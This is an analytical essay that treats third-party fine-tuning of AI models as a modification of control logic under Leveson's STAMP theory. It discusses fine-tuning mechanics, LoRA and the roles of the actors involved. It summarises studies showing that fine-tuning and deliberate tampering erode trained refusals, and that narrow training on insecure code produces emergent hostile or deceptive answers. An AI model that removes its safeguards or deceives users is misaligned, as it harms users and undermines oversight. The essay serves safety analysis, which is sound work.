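# Third-party fine-tuning of AI models as a change to control logic that the original developer does not oversee

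## Background: safety as control, and what fine-tuning is

Third-party fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model by someone other than the organisation that built it. A bank might do it to get a chatbot that answers in the bank's style, or a hobbyist to get a model that stays in character. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so it can also change behaviour that the original developer put there for safety reasons.

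Safety engineers have seen similar changes before. A maintenance crew edits a machine's software without its designers' knowledge, and a protection that depended on the old software stops working. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents, treats such changes as a distinct type of cause. Nancy Leveson of MIT set out the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), mostly using aerospace accidents, though she argues that it applies to any complex system.

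### Constraints in place of failures

Most methods of accident analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. A part breaks or a person makes a mistake, which causes another event, and so on until the loss occurs. Engineers who think this way build stronger parts, add backups and put barriers between one event and the next.

Leveson objects that many modern accidents involve no broken part. Her clearest case is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day, the computer had just released catalyst into the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the settings, so the water stayed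 at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, even though every component, including the software, had worked as its designers had specified.

The plant lacked a rule that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow. Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint, and uses constraints instead of failure events as the basic unit of her theory. In her theory, an accident happens when the people, organisations and machines that control a system do not adequately enforce its safety constraints. The constraint on the reactor plant leads to a constraint on its software, which must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

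Safety is therefore a property of a system, never of a part alone. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to work out its reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification, but not its safety, which depends on the plant around it. A component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another.

The theory also changes what an investigator looks for. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer, intending to select the Rozo radio beacon, and the computer turned the plane toward a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations for that one step in the accident, from a hurried crew to the lack of a single international standard for navigation databases. Each fully accounts for what happened, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can pick whichever is convenient and stop there. Leveson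 wants investigators to identify all seven, and she concedes that STAMP will therefore probably be of little use in lawsuits.

### The control loop

Enforcing a constraint requires acting on the system and observing what happens. STAMP represents this as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, sends control actions to a process, receives feedback about the process's state, and acts again.

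The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a hazard-analysis method based on STAMP, describes every controller as having a control algorithm and a process model. The control algorithm is the decision-making procedure that determines which control actions the controller provides. The process model is the controller's beliefs about what it controls. In a human controller, these are roughly the operating procedures and the mental picture.

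A thermostat is a simple example of a controller with both a process model and an algorithm. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes its process model as containing the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a few facts about how temperature changes. The algorithm turns the heating on when the room is colder than the target and off when the room reaches it.

The process model and the control algorithm can go wrong separately. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, the movement of its unfolding legs produced false sensor signals. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The rule to shut down the engines on landing was right, but the process model was false, so better information would have saved the lander. At the English reactor, the computer correctly detected that the gearbox was low on oil but then applied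 the wrong rule, so it needed a different algorithm.

Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that anything must meet in order to control a system:

1. **A goal.** In STAMP the goals are the safety constraints that the controller has to enforce.
2. **The ability to act.** The controller must be able to affect the state of the system.
3. **A model.** The controller must be, or must contain, a model of the system.
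4. **The ability to observe.** The controller must be able to find out what state the system is in.

Observation is easy to get wrong because a measuring channel can carry the wrong information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had. But the indicator was wired to show only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

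A control action does not guarantee a result. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow on a control diagram means only that somebody has provided a way to send the command, and the process may still not follow it.

### Development and operation

Real systems contain many control loops, stacked in levels. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and gets feedback from it. Leveson's top level is the legislature. Regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts are below it, followed by company management, then the managers of particular projects or operations, and finally the people and machines that handle the physical process. A regulator's control actions are rules, certificates and penalties, and its feedback includes incident reports and audits.

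Her general diagram has two of these hierarchies side by side, one for system development and one for system operation. The split reflects how industries work. For example, an aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, while airlines fly the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration is split the same way, with one group certifying aircraft types and another supervising airlines.

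Neither hierarchy can keep the system safe alone, so information has to pass between them. Manufacturers must tell their customers what assumptions about the operating environment the safety analysis relied on, and how to operate the product safely. Operators must report back on how it performs. Leveson adds that, at the end of development, the maintenance group should receive the results of the hazard analyses, documentation of the safety-related design features and the reasons for the design, and should use them whenever it changes the system.

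*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), a recent restatement of the theory, adds three management terms to the control loop. The controller has responsibility, its authority is the set of control actions it may take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. An organisation can have one of these without the others. For example, a safety office that must prevent explosions but has no power to stop production has responsibility without authority.

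### How a control algorithm goes wrong

Leveson uses the loop to classify the flaws that lead to hazards. The three main categories are inadequate enforcement of constraints, inadequate execution of control actions, and inadequate or missing feedback. Enforcement is inadequate when nobody has identified the hazard, or when somebody has but the control actions do not deal with it. Control actions can fail to deal with an identified hazard because the process model is wrong, because several controllers coordinate badly, or because the control algorithm does not enforce the constraints. Leveson lists the control algorithm flaw as item 1.2.1 and gives it three causes.

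One is a flaw in how the algorithm was created. The English reactor is an example, since its rule for handling faults was unsafe from the day the programmers wrote it.

Another is a change in the process with no matching change in the algorithm. Leveson calls this "asynchronous evolution", a term borrowed from the French researcher Jacques Leplat for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its builders had kept guidance software from the Ariane 4, and that software shut down when it met a value it could not convert. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory data out of the software's specification.

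Slower changes can do the same damage. Designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors then began to implant pacemakers in children. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, early tests showed that a catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years and, as Leveson recounts, nobody repeated the tests. In 2014, the two substances reacted during a restart and the reactor exploded. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion.

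The remaining cause is incorrect modification or adaptation, in which someone changes the algorithm even though the process may stay the same. Maintainers may modify an automated controller inadequately, or human controllers may drift away from the procedure in practice. This cause bears most directly on fine-tuning, but Leveson covers it most briefly, with a single clause in 2004 and almost the same clause in her 2011 book. Her nearest example is the SOHO solar observatory. Ground controllers lost contact with it in 1998, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change to one of their procedures.

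Leveson's work does outline a remedy. She has in mind a maintainer who modifies the system from within the operation hierarchy and should have access to the designers' hazard analysis. In 2026 she writes that accidents usually follow some type of change, and that companies too often skip their own procedures for reviewing changes.

This classification is useful for finding places where control may break down, but it gives no estimate of how often each kind of breakdown happens. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur. They report that, in every comparison with older techniques, the method based on STAMP found all the accident scenarios the older ones found and many more. Leveson is more guarded in 2026. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, at least with HAZOP, the most common method in the process industry, and that the published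 ones have weaknesses, such as simple test cases and teams new to her method.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's weights, which number in the billions for a large model, determine those probabilities. The developer first sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then adjusts them in further rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

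Fine-tuning continues this process with new data. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the output the trainer wants, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. For the bank, the prompt might be a customer's message about a stolen card, and the output an ideal reply written by the bank's staff.

The computer measures how far the model is from producing the desired output. With prompt x, desired tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and weights w, the usual measure is the loss

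L(w) = −Σₜ log p_w(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each desired token a high probability. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add 0.69.

Next the computer works out the gradient of the loss, which indicates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

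w_new = w − η∇L(w).

The learning rate, η, sets how far the parameters move. This is the simplest form of a gradient step. In practice, the trainer averages the loss over a batch of examples before each step. According to OpenAI, larger batches mean less frequent updates with lower variance. A fine-tuning job repeats the step for one or more passes through the data.

Each fine-tuning step changes whichever weights it can to reduce the loss on the new examples, including any that the developer's safety training relied on. The calculation does not take into account what a weight is for.

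Full fine-tuning can update every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the original model. It takes less memory to freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Many of a model's weights are arranged in large grids. LoRA replaces a grid W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter for that grid holds 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. The modifier can keep the adapter as a small separate file and load it alongside the model, or add BA into W permanently. Either way, the model computes its output from the sum, so an adapter affects behaviour as a change to the original weights would.

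### Where it happens and who takes part

A third party can fine-tune a model in three ways, and they differ in who holds the weights.

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. In OpenAI's version, the customer builds a dataset, uploads it, starts a training job on a base model and evaluates the result. The developer's computers do the training and run the finished model. OpenAI is now closing this service in stages. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

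Cloud companies offer a similar service, sometimes for another company's models. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes an interface for submitting training files for several OpenAI models. The software vendor Tessl, writing about OpenAI's withdrawal, reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

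The other way is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and train it on one's own or rented machines. The modifier needs no account with the developer and sends it no data. Adapter methods such as LoRA have made this affordable for small firms and individuals.

Third-party fine-tuning involves five kinds of actor. The developer trained the original model. The modifier is anyone else who fine-tunes that model or otherwise alters its weights, and the altered model is called a derivative. The host runs fine-tuning jobs, serves modified models or distributes their weights. The deployer uses a model in a product or service. The regulator is the public body that makes or enforces rules for the other four.

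Suppose a small software firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it on customer-service conversations and uploads the modified version to a model-sharing site. An airline then installs it on its help page. The firm is the modifier, the site is a host and the airline is the deployer. One organisation can fill several roles. Google is both developer and host when a customer fine-tunes Gemini on Vertex AI. If the airline had fine-tuned the model itself and run it on its own servers, it would have been modifier, host and deployer.

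## Is fine-tuning a change to a control algorithm?

Leveson drew up her classification for autopilots, plant computers and the people who run them. Applying it to a fine-tuned language model takes an argument with three premises:

1. A deployed model controls something, or advises whoever does.
2. The model's trained way of turning inputs into outputs does the work of a control algorithm.
3. Fine-tuning changes that way of turning inputs into outputs.

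If all the premises hold, fine-tuning modifies a control algorithm, and a harmful fine-tune falls under incorrect modification in Leveson's list. Each premise is plausible but needs some qualification.

### Whether the model controls anything

Some AI systems are controllers. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines an insulin-dosing program that researchers in Canada are developing for people who use an artificial pancreas. The program sets the dose and the pump delivers it, with no human decision in between. A coding agent that can change a company's software is also a controller, and the software is the process it controls.

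Many language models are used only for advice, though. A bank's chatbot gives a customer instructions for disputing a payment, and the customer decides what to do. Arguably, the customer is the controller and the chatbot only provides information.

Leveson rejects the same objection about older software. People commonly argued that a decision aid was not safety-critical because it informs a human controller and sends no commands of its own. She argues that the aid controls the process indirectly and that an error in it can lead to an accident. One of her examples is TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. The pilot may ignore the advice, but she still describes the pilot as the system's main actuator, the part of a control loop that carries out commands.

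The less free people are to ignore advice, the closer it comes to control. Rismani and colleagues also studied a Dutch system that predicts sepsis in premature babies before a doctor suspects it. Its alert is just information if doctors may disregard it, but the same code controls what they do if the hospital requires them to act on it.

Leveson's reply works only where the advice can affect a hazardous process. A model fine-tuned to write birthday limericks is not in a relevant control loop. A stranger who asks a model how to make a nerve agent is a more awkward case, because it would be odd to treat the stranger as a controller whom the model should help to control a process well.

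It is more natural to treat the model as the controlled process and the developer or deployer as the controller, with the constraint that the model must not produce such instructions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can occupy either position. Fine-tuning then changes the process, and the danger is that filters and tests made for the old model stay the same. That would be asynchronous evolution, the flaw behind the Ariane 5 loss, rather than incorrect modification.

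A trained refusal could also count as a control. Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, include interlocks among the ways to enforce a constraint through design. An interlock is a device that stops a machine from running in an unsafe state, such as with its access door open. If a refusal is something like an interlock, someone who trains it away has modified a control. Both diagrams are legitimate, so an analyst has to state which one they are using before saying what kind of flaw a fine-tune introduced.

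### Rules and beliefs in the same weights

The second premise seems easy to establish at first. A customer-service agent receives feedback as text, such as a customer's message or the result of a database search, and some of its output tokens form commands, such as an instruction to issue a refund. Any rule it follows for refunds is somewhere in the weights, unless the deployer has written it into the prompt or the surrounding software.

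But many of the agent's beliefs are also in the weights. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process, based on its original training "or further fine-tuning". By that definition, fine-tuning changes the process model. Rismani and colleagues instead treat a deficiency in a model's training as an inadequate control algorithm, but say that an analyst could record a change in its latent representation, the internal numerical code it uses for its inputs, as a change in the process model. In the insulin program, the two are separate parts, with a map of the environment as the process model and a reward model as the control algorithm. Ordinary language models are not built with that division, and a single gradient step may alter both.

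The bank's training examples could give its chatbot a false belief, such as that a card freeze takes effect at once when it actually takes an hour. They could also teach it a bad rule, such as lifting a freeze without checking who is asking. Training produces both faults through the same calculation on the same set of weights. An investigator could try to tell them apart by putting the correct fact into the prompt. If the chatbot then behaves properly, the fault was probably in its beliefs. If it still misbehaves, the rule isn't necessarily at fault, because a model can ignore a fact in its prompt for unrelated reasons.

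The line between control algorithm and process model is blurred in conventional controllers as well as in neural networks. Leveson wrote in 2004 that any controller's model of its process must contain the current state, the ways the state can change, and the required relationships among the system's variables, which she calls the control laws. So even a conventional controller's process model contains part of what one might call its control rule. She still lists flawed algorithms and flawed process models separately, and the distinction is useful because they need different fixes.

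### How much a fine-tune changes

The third premise is true almost by definition, since the weights determine the model's outputs and fine-tuning alters the weights. But one can dispute whether the change matters, because a model fine-tuned to sign its messages with the bank's name may handle every dangerous request exactly as before.

Research on self-adaptive systems has a classification for this. These are systems that alter their own behaviour as they run, such as a vehicle that retunes its electronic brake controller. One part, the managing system, makes changes to another part, the managed system, which does the actual work. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort the changes into four types:

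| Type | What the managing system may do | When engineers establish safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that do not affect any safety-critical function | No safety case needed for the change itself |
| I | Choose from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions | At design time |
| II | Choose from a fixed set of options that are safe only in certain conditions | At design time, with a check of the conditions before each change |
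| III | Make changes that nobody has listed, or that nobody can show to be safe in advance | At run time, as part of making the change |

A modifier who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred polite emails probably believes the change is Type 0. But the training also alters weights that don't govern politeness, and the modifier has no list of what else changed. Until someone tests the derivative model, it is safer to treat the change as Type III. If a developer offered a menu of adapters, each tested for stated uses, its customers' changes would be closer to Type II.

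Diemert and Weber also criticise earlier hazard analyses for examining the managed system and ignoring hazards that the managing system might cause. Their diagram fits fine-tuning well in this respect. The modifier is a controller whose process is another controller, the training job is the control action, and any tests the modifier runs afterwards are the feedback. The two cases differ in who is in charge, because Diemert and Weber analyse the managing and managed systems as a single system at design time, while a modifier may never have spoken to the developer.

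The original argument holds only in a narrower form. When a model acts on a hazardous process, or advises someone who does, fine-tuning modifies a controller and may change its control algorithm, its representation of the process, or both. When the model is itself the controlled process, fine-tuning changes that process, and the existing controls may no longer suit it. In either case, only tests of the particular fine-tuned model in its intended use can show whether the change is dangerous.

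### What makes a modification "incorrect"

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer every question about drug overdoses. The fine-tuning works as the company intended, but it removes the developer's constraint against giving such information. Did the company modify the model incorrectly?

Leveson does not define inadequate modification, but she lists it among the reasons control algorithms fail to enforce safety constraints. So the test is whether the system still enforces its constraints after the change. A modification can fail this test even if it produces the result the modifier intended. The English reactor's computer also did what its programmers intended.

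Leveson also notes that studies of nuclear plants repeatedly find operators departing from written instructions, often for sensible reasons given their workload. She draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and his colleague Pejtersen to distinguish two meanings of error. It can mean departing from the official procedure, or from the effective procedure that competent people normally use. She adds that most decisions are sound by the standards of the person making them, and that people may not see how a decision affects other parts of the system. Someone who modifies a model can therefore do competent work, for a good reason, and still leave a constraint unenforced.

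This leaves open whose constraints count. The developer's constraints do not automatically count just because it built the model. Developers write usage rules for many reasons, some of which have little to do with safety. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI laboratory from the developer's point of view and lists theft of the laboratory's intellectual property as a loss. It assigns loss of life to a higher-level stakeholder, society. Rismani and colleagues count damage to a company's reputation as a loss in one of their cases, and observe that people disagree about which outcomes of AI are harmful.

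A developer's constraint may also be wrong for the new setting. A refusal to discuss lethal doses makes sense in a chatbot for the general public but could be dangerous in a poison-control centre. Leveson writes that when technology changes quickly, people at lower levels may need to add to the controls they receive from above, or modify them to fit the situation. In her account, people can adapt a system safely as long as they stay within its safety constraints.

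The most defensible reading is that a modification is incorrect when the system using the derivative no longer enforces a constraint that the system's own hazards require. The developer's rules are good evidence of those constraints, especially where the developer has studied a hazard that the modifier has not, but they are not the standard itself. The overdose model may therefore be a correct modification in the poison-control centre and an incorrect one on a public website. If someone uploads a derivative with no use in mind, there may be no answer yet, although a few hazards, such as detailed help with nerve agents, are serious enough that a public release would breach the constraint whatever the intended use.

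### Whether deliberate removal is an accident

Some people who modify a model want to remove its safeguards. The harm that follows is not an accident in the ordinary sense, so a theory of accidents might seem useless here.

Leveson's lecture slides define an accident more broadly, as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and add that this "includes inadvertent and intentional (so includes security)". The definition can include intentional losses if "undesired and unplanned" describes the view of the people whose system it is. For example, if a fraudster removes a model's refusals and uses it to rob a bank's customers, the loss is unplanned from the point of view of the bank and its customers, even though the fraudster planned it. The slides also list STPA-Sec, a version of Leveson's hazard-analysis method for security.

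The accident is any loss that results from removing a model's refusals, not the removal itself. A safety researcher may train away the refusals as deliberately as a fraudster would, to test how easily they can be removed, and then delete the modified model without harming anyone.

Intent matters more for the choice of remedy. The safety documents that Leveson wants designers to give maintainers would help a well-meaning modifier who broke something without realizing it, but someone who wants the safeguards gone could use them as a list of things to remove. Although the theory covers both people, an analyst should not expect one control to work on both. Barrett and colleagues exclude malevolent humans from their analysis, though they say the method applies equally well to security.

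### Hard cases

People change the behaviour of AI systems in many ways besides ordinary fine-tuning. It is useful to sort these by whether someone other than the developer has changed the numbers the model uses to compute its output.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of the user's messages, changes what the product does without changing the model's weights. An instruction such as "never issue a refund above £50" is in practice a rule. So the deployer has changed the product's control algorithm but not the model's, and deleting the prompt restores the earlier behaviour. The prompt resembles a new operating procedure for an employee, whose training still affects how well they follow it. Barrett and colleagues list an updated system prompt among the ways a human controller can act on an AI system in use.

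A retrieval database is a collection of documents from which software copies relevant passages into the prompt. Changing the documents mostly changes the system's beliefs. Diemert and Weber treat the knowledge store of a self-adaptive system as a process model that several controllers share, and a bank's table of current fees fits that description. But the store they describe can also hold a model of the system's goals. If the bank adds its procedure for unblocking accounts, the database contains rules as well as facts, and an error in the procedure is closer to a flawed algorithm.

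An adapter that a host loads at run time leaves the developer's file unchanged, but the model still computes with it, so this is fine-tuning like any other. However, the host can switch adapters between requests, so an investigator needs to know which one was active when an incident occurred. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model, identifies similar problems in the software around the model: calls that nobody logs, and two documents that come from different model versions with no indication that they do.

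Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Whoever compresses a model normally wants its behaviour to stay the same and may use no new training examples. But the rounded weights define a slightly different function from the one the developer tested, so compression is still a modification, though it may be harmless.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them: w = ½(w_A + w_B). It counts as a modification of both parent models. Because a model's output is not proportional to its weights, the merged model need not behave like an average of its parents, and testing the parents does not establish how it will behave. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar satellite whose launch vehicle flew with erroneous data from a software load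 tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed that someone else was doing so. People could make the same assumption about a merged model, because two sets of developers or modifiers worked on its parents.

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, does not change the model that supplied them. The person doing it is creating a control algorithm, so if the new model lacks a safeguard, the fault belongs under Leveson's heading for flaws in creation. The safeguard could easily be missing if the training examples contained no refusals. If the person trains an existing open-weight model instead of a new one, they are modifying that model, but still not the one that supplied the outputs.

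The developer's own update also changes the weights and can break a constraint as thoroughly as a third party's fine-tune, although the people making the change should have the original hazard analysis available. For those who rely on the model, the two kinds of change can look much the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe a "model swap discontinuity", in which a model's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to its predecessor. The deployer's controls are then out of date, which is another case of asynchronous evolution.

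### How published analyses draw the loop

Safety researchers who have begun to apply STPA to AI systems disagree on where to put the model. Barrett and colleagues put it in the controlled process, under a human controller such as an employee of the service provider. They exclude automated AI controllers from their detailed work, along with regulators and other higher levels. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

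Carlucci and colleagues put a coding agent in the middle of the control structure. The controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself, and the process at the bottom is the company's code. The engineer and the agent are therefore controllers that are also controlled. Rismani and colleagues go further and let the position depend on the context, as with the sepsis alert. The controllers in their cases include data-collection teams, a database manager and the insulin pump.

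The model changes described in this literature are usually made by the system's own operators. Barrett and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a remedy, where an operator might deploy a fine-tuned AI to manage another that is misbehaving. Their examples of how a control algorithm becomes inadequate include a flawed specification, a flawed implementation and change over time, but not a bad modification by someone else. Rismani and colleagues do identify retraining and updates as a source of hazards, because these changes can outpace the safeguards around a model, and suggest that conventional STPA does not typically cover this.

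*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) includes the closest thing to a modifier. It analyses an app that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT, and examines one control action in detail, in which data scientists change the version of the language model or alter its prompts. They might upgrade too early, trusting the new version without checking how it works with the app's other software. A customer who fine-tunes a model could make the same mistake. But these data scientists work on the app itself, and they choose between versions without training one.

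None of these control structures includes an outside company that retrains the model, partly because of how analysts draw boundaries. Carlucci and colleagues stop at the edge of the developer's organisation. Rismani and colleagues advise including the parts of a system that its designers have some control over, and compare this to a roofing company that can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. An analyst who follows that advice on a developer's behalf will tend to leave out anyone who downloads the weights, however much their changes affect safety. The method does not require this, since Rismani and colleagues let analysts draw as many boundaries as they need to cover the losses. One boundary could enclose the modifier's training work, with the modifier as the controller and the derivative model as the controlled process.

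## What fine-tuning does to trained safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a developer trained into a model, whatever the fine-tuning is for, because they depend on the same weights as every other answer. A separate filter is less fragile. If a bank puts one between its chatbot and its customers, the filter will still be there after the bank fine-tunes the chatbot. Researchers have measured the damage from ordinary customisation, training on one narrow task and deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, and it varies a great deal.

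### Why nothing protects a refusal

Over a whole dataset, in which xᵢ is a customer's message and yᵢ is the bank's ideal reply, the loss that fine-tuning minimises is

L(w) = −Σᵢ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ).

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same objective, with a system prompt as part of the input. Every term in the sum comes from the bank's own examples, so two versions of the chatbot that give the same replies to those examples have the same loss, even if one refuses to help with fraud and the other writes scam emails on request.

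Whether a refusal survives therefore depends on a side effect of the training. Let h be a harmful request and r a refusal of it. A small gradient step with learning rate η changes the log-probability of the refusal by approximately

Δ log p_w(r | h) ≈ η Σᵢ ∇log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ) · ∇log p_w(r | h).

Each product on the right depends on the angle between the direction in which the weights would move to make one of the bank's replies more likely and the direction that would make the refusal more likely. If the two directions are perpendicular, that example has no effect on the refusal. The example strengthens the refusal if they point partly the same way, as they probably would if the bank's reply were itself a refusal, and weakens it if they point partly opposite ways. The modifier does not normally calculate these products.

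To keep the old behaviour, the modifier has to add a term for it. One option is to penalise departures from the original model's outputs:

L(w) + λ Σⱼ KL(p_w₀(· | zⱼ) ‖ p_w(· | zⱼ)).

Here w₀ stands for the original weights, the zⱼ are reference prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and answers it with probability 0.01, while the fine-tuned model does each half the time. The divergence is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. With λ = 1, the weakened refusal would add 0.64 to the loss, and the penalty would push the model back toward refusing.

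This penalty preserves only behaviour that the reference prompts cover. If they are all routine banking questions, the 0.64 never enters the calculation. A cruder penalty, λ‖w − w₀‖², discourages any change to the weights and needs no reference prompts. But it treats all weights alike, and a small change in the wrong direction may be enough to lose a refusal. Both penalties also discourage the changes the modifier wants, so a large λ protects the old behaviour but makes the new task harder to learn. Qi and colleagues mention regularised fine-tuning, as such methods are called, as a possible remedy, but leave the trade-off to later work.

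### Ordinary fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tested what happens when a customer with no bad intentions fine-tunes a model. They used two prominent models of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through the company's fine-tuning service) and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained the models on public datasets commonly used to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain text instructions with suitable responses, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images.

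To measure safety, they wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5, the worst grade. It rose in every case after a single pass through the data:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
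| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

They offer two possible explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier while learning something new. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. A dataset like Alpaca contains many examples of doing what the user asked, and in terms of the formula above, training on them may make the model less likely to refuse.

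Qi and colleagues had fine-tuned Llama-2 with the officially recommended settings. When they raised the learning rate and used smaller batches, the model generally lost more of its safety. More passes through the data did not always increase this loss, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

After fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets, both models' safety behaviour was consistently weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other seven categories. A bank that checked its new chatbot with a few questions about weapons could miss a loss of safety on fraud, the category that matters most to it.

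Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and trusts the developer's safety training to carry over. In STAMP terms, the company's process model is false because it describes the original model rather than the tutor. Nothing in the fine-tuning job corrects this error, since the loss can fall smoothly while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

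The effect has also appeared in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including members of the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, to nine kinds of tampering. Two of these simulate a well-meaning person training a model on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Both still made models more harmful, with little loss of general ability.

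The size of that effect is harder to judge. TamperBench scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the harmless training and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. But Hossain and colleagues ran each kind of training with 40 settings and reported the most harmful result that left the model's abilities mostly intact. An ordinary customer runs one or a few jobs and isn't searching for the worst outcome, so 0.35 is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The rates Qi and colleagues measured with recommended settings are a better guide to what such a customer might see, although they come from older models.

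### Narrow training with broad effects

The training data in those experiments covered many kinds of request, but training on a single task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of replies that gave users code with security holes and did not mention the holes. The models then gave some hostile or deceptive answers to general questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

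To check whether any fine-tuning on code would disturb a model's earlier training in this way, researchers can train a second copy of the model on secure code as a control. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes such an experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The researchers compared three versions of each model: one with no extra training, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code with the same recipe. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. Alignment fell after the insecure-code training in all four model families.

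*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o in which training on insecure code increased misalignment on all six benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment benchmark. The researchers suggest that deception rose most because writing insecure code without saying so is close to deception. If they are right, the training was less narrow than it looks, because every example also trained the model to mislead the user.

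The effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier experiment that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Its own tests covered open models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, each fine-tuned twice with only the random seed changed. Some models showed a significant effect in one run but not the other, and the paper classes their misalignment as "inconsistent". A modifier who tests one run and finds no misalignment therefore has limited evidence about the next run on the same data.

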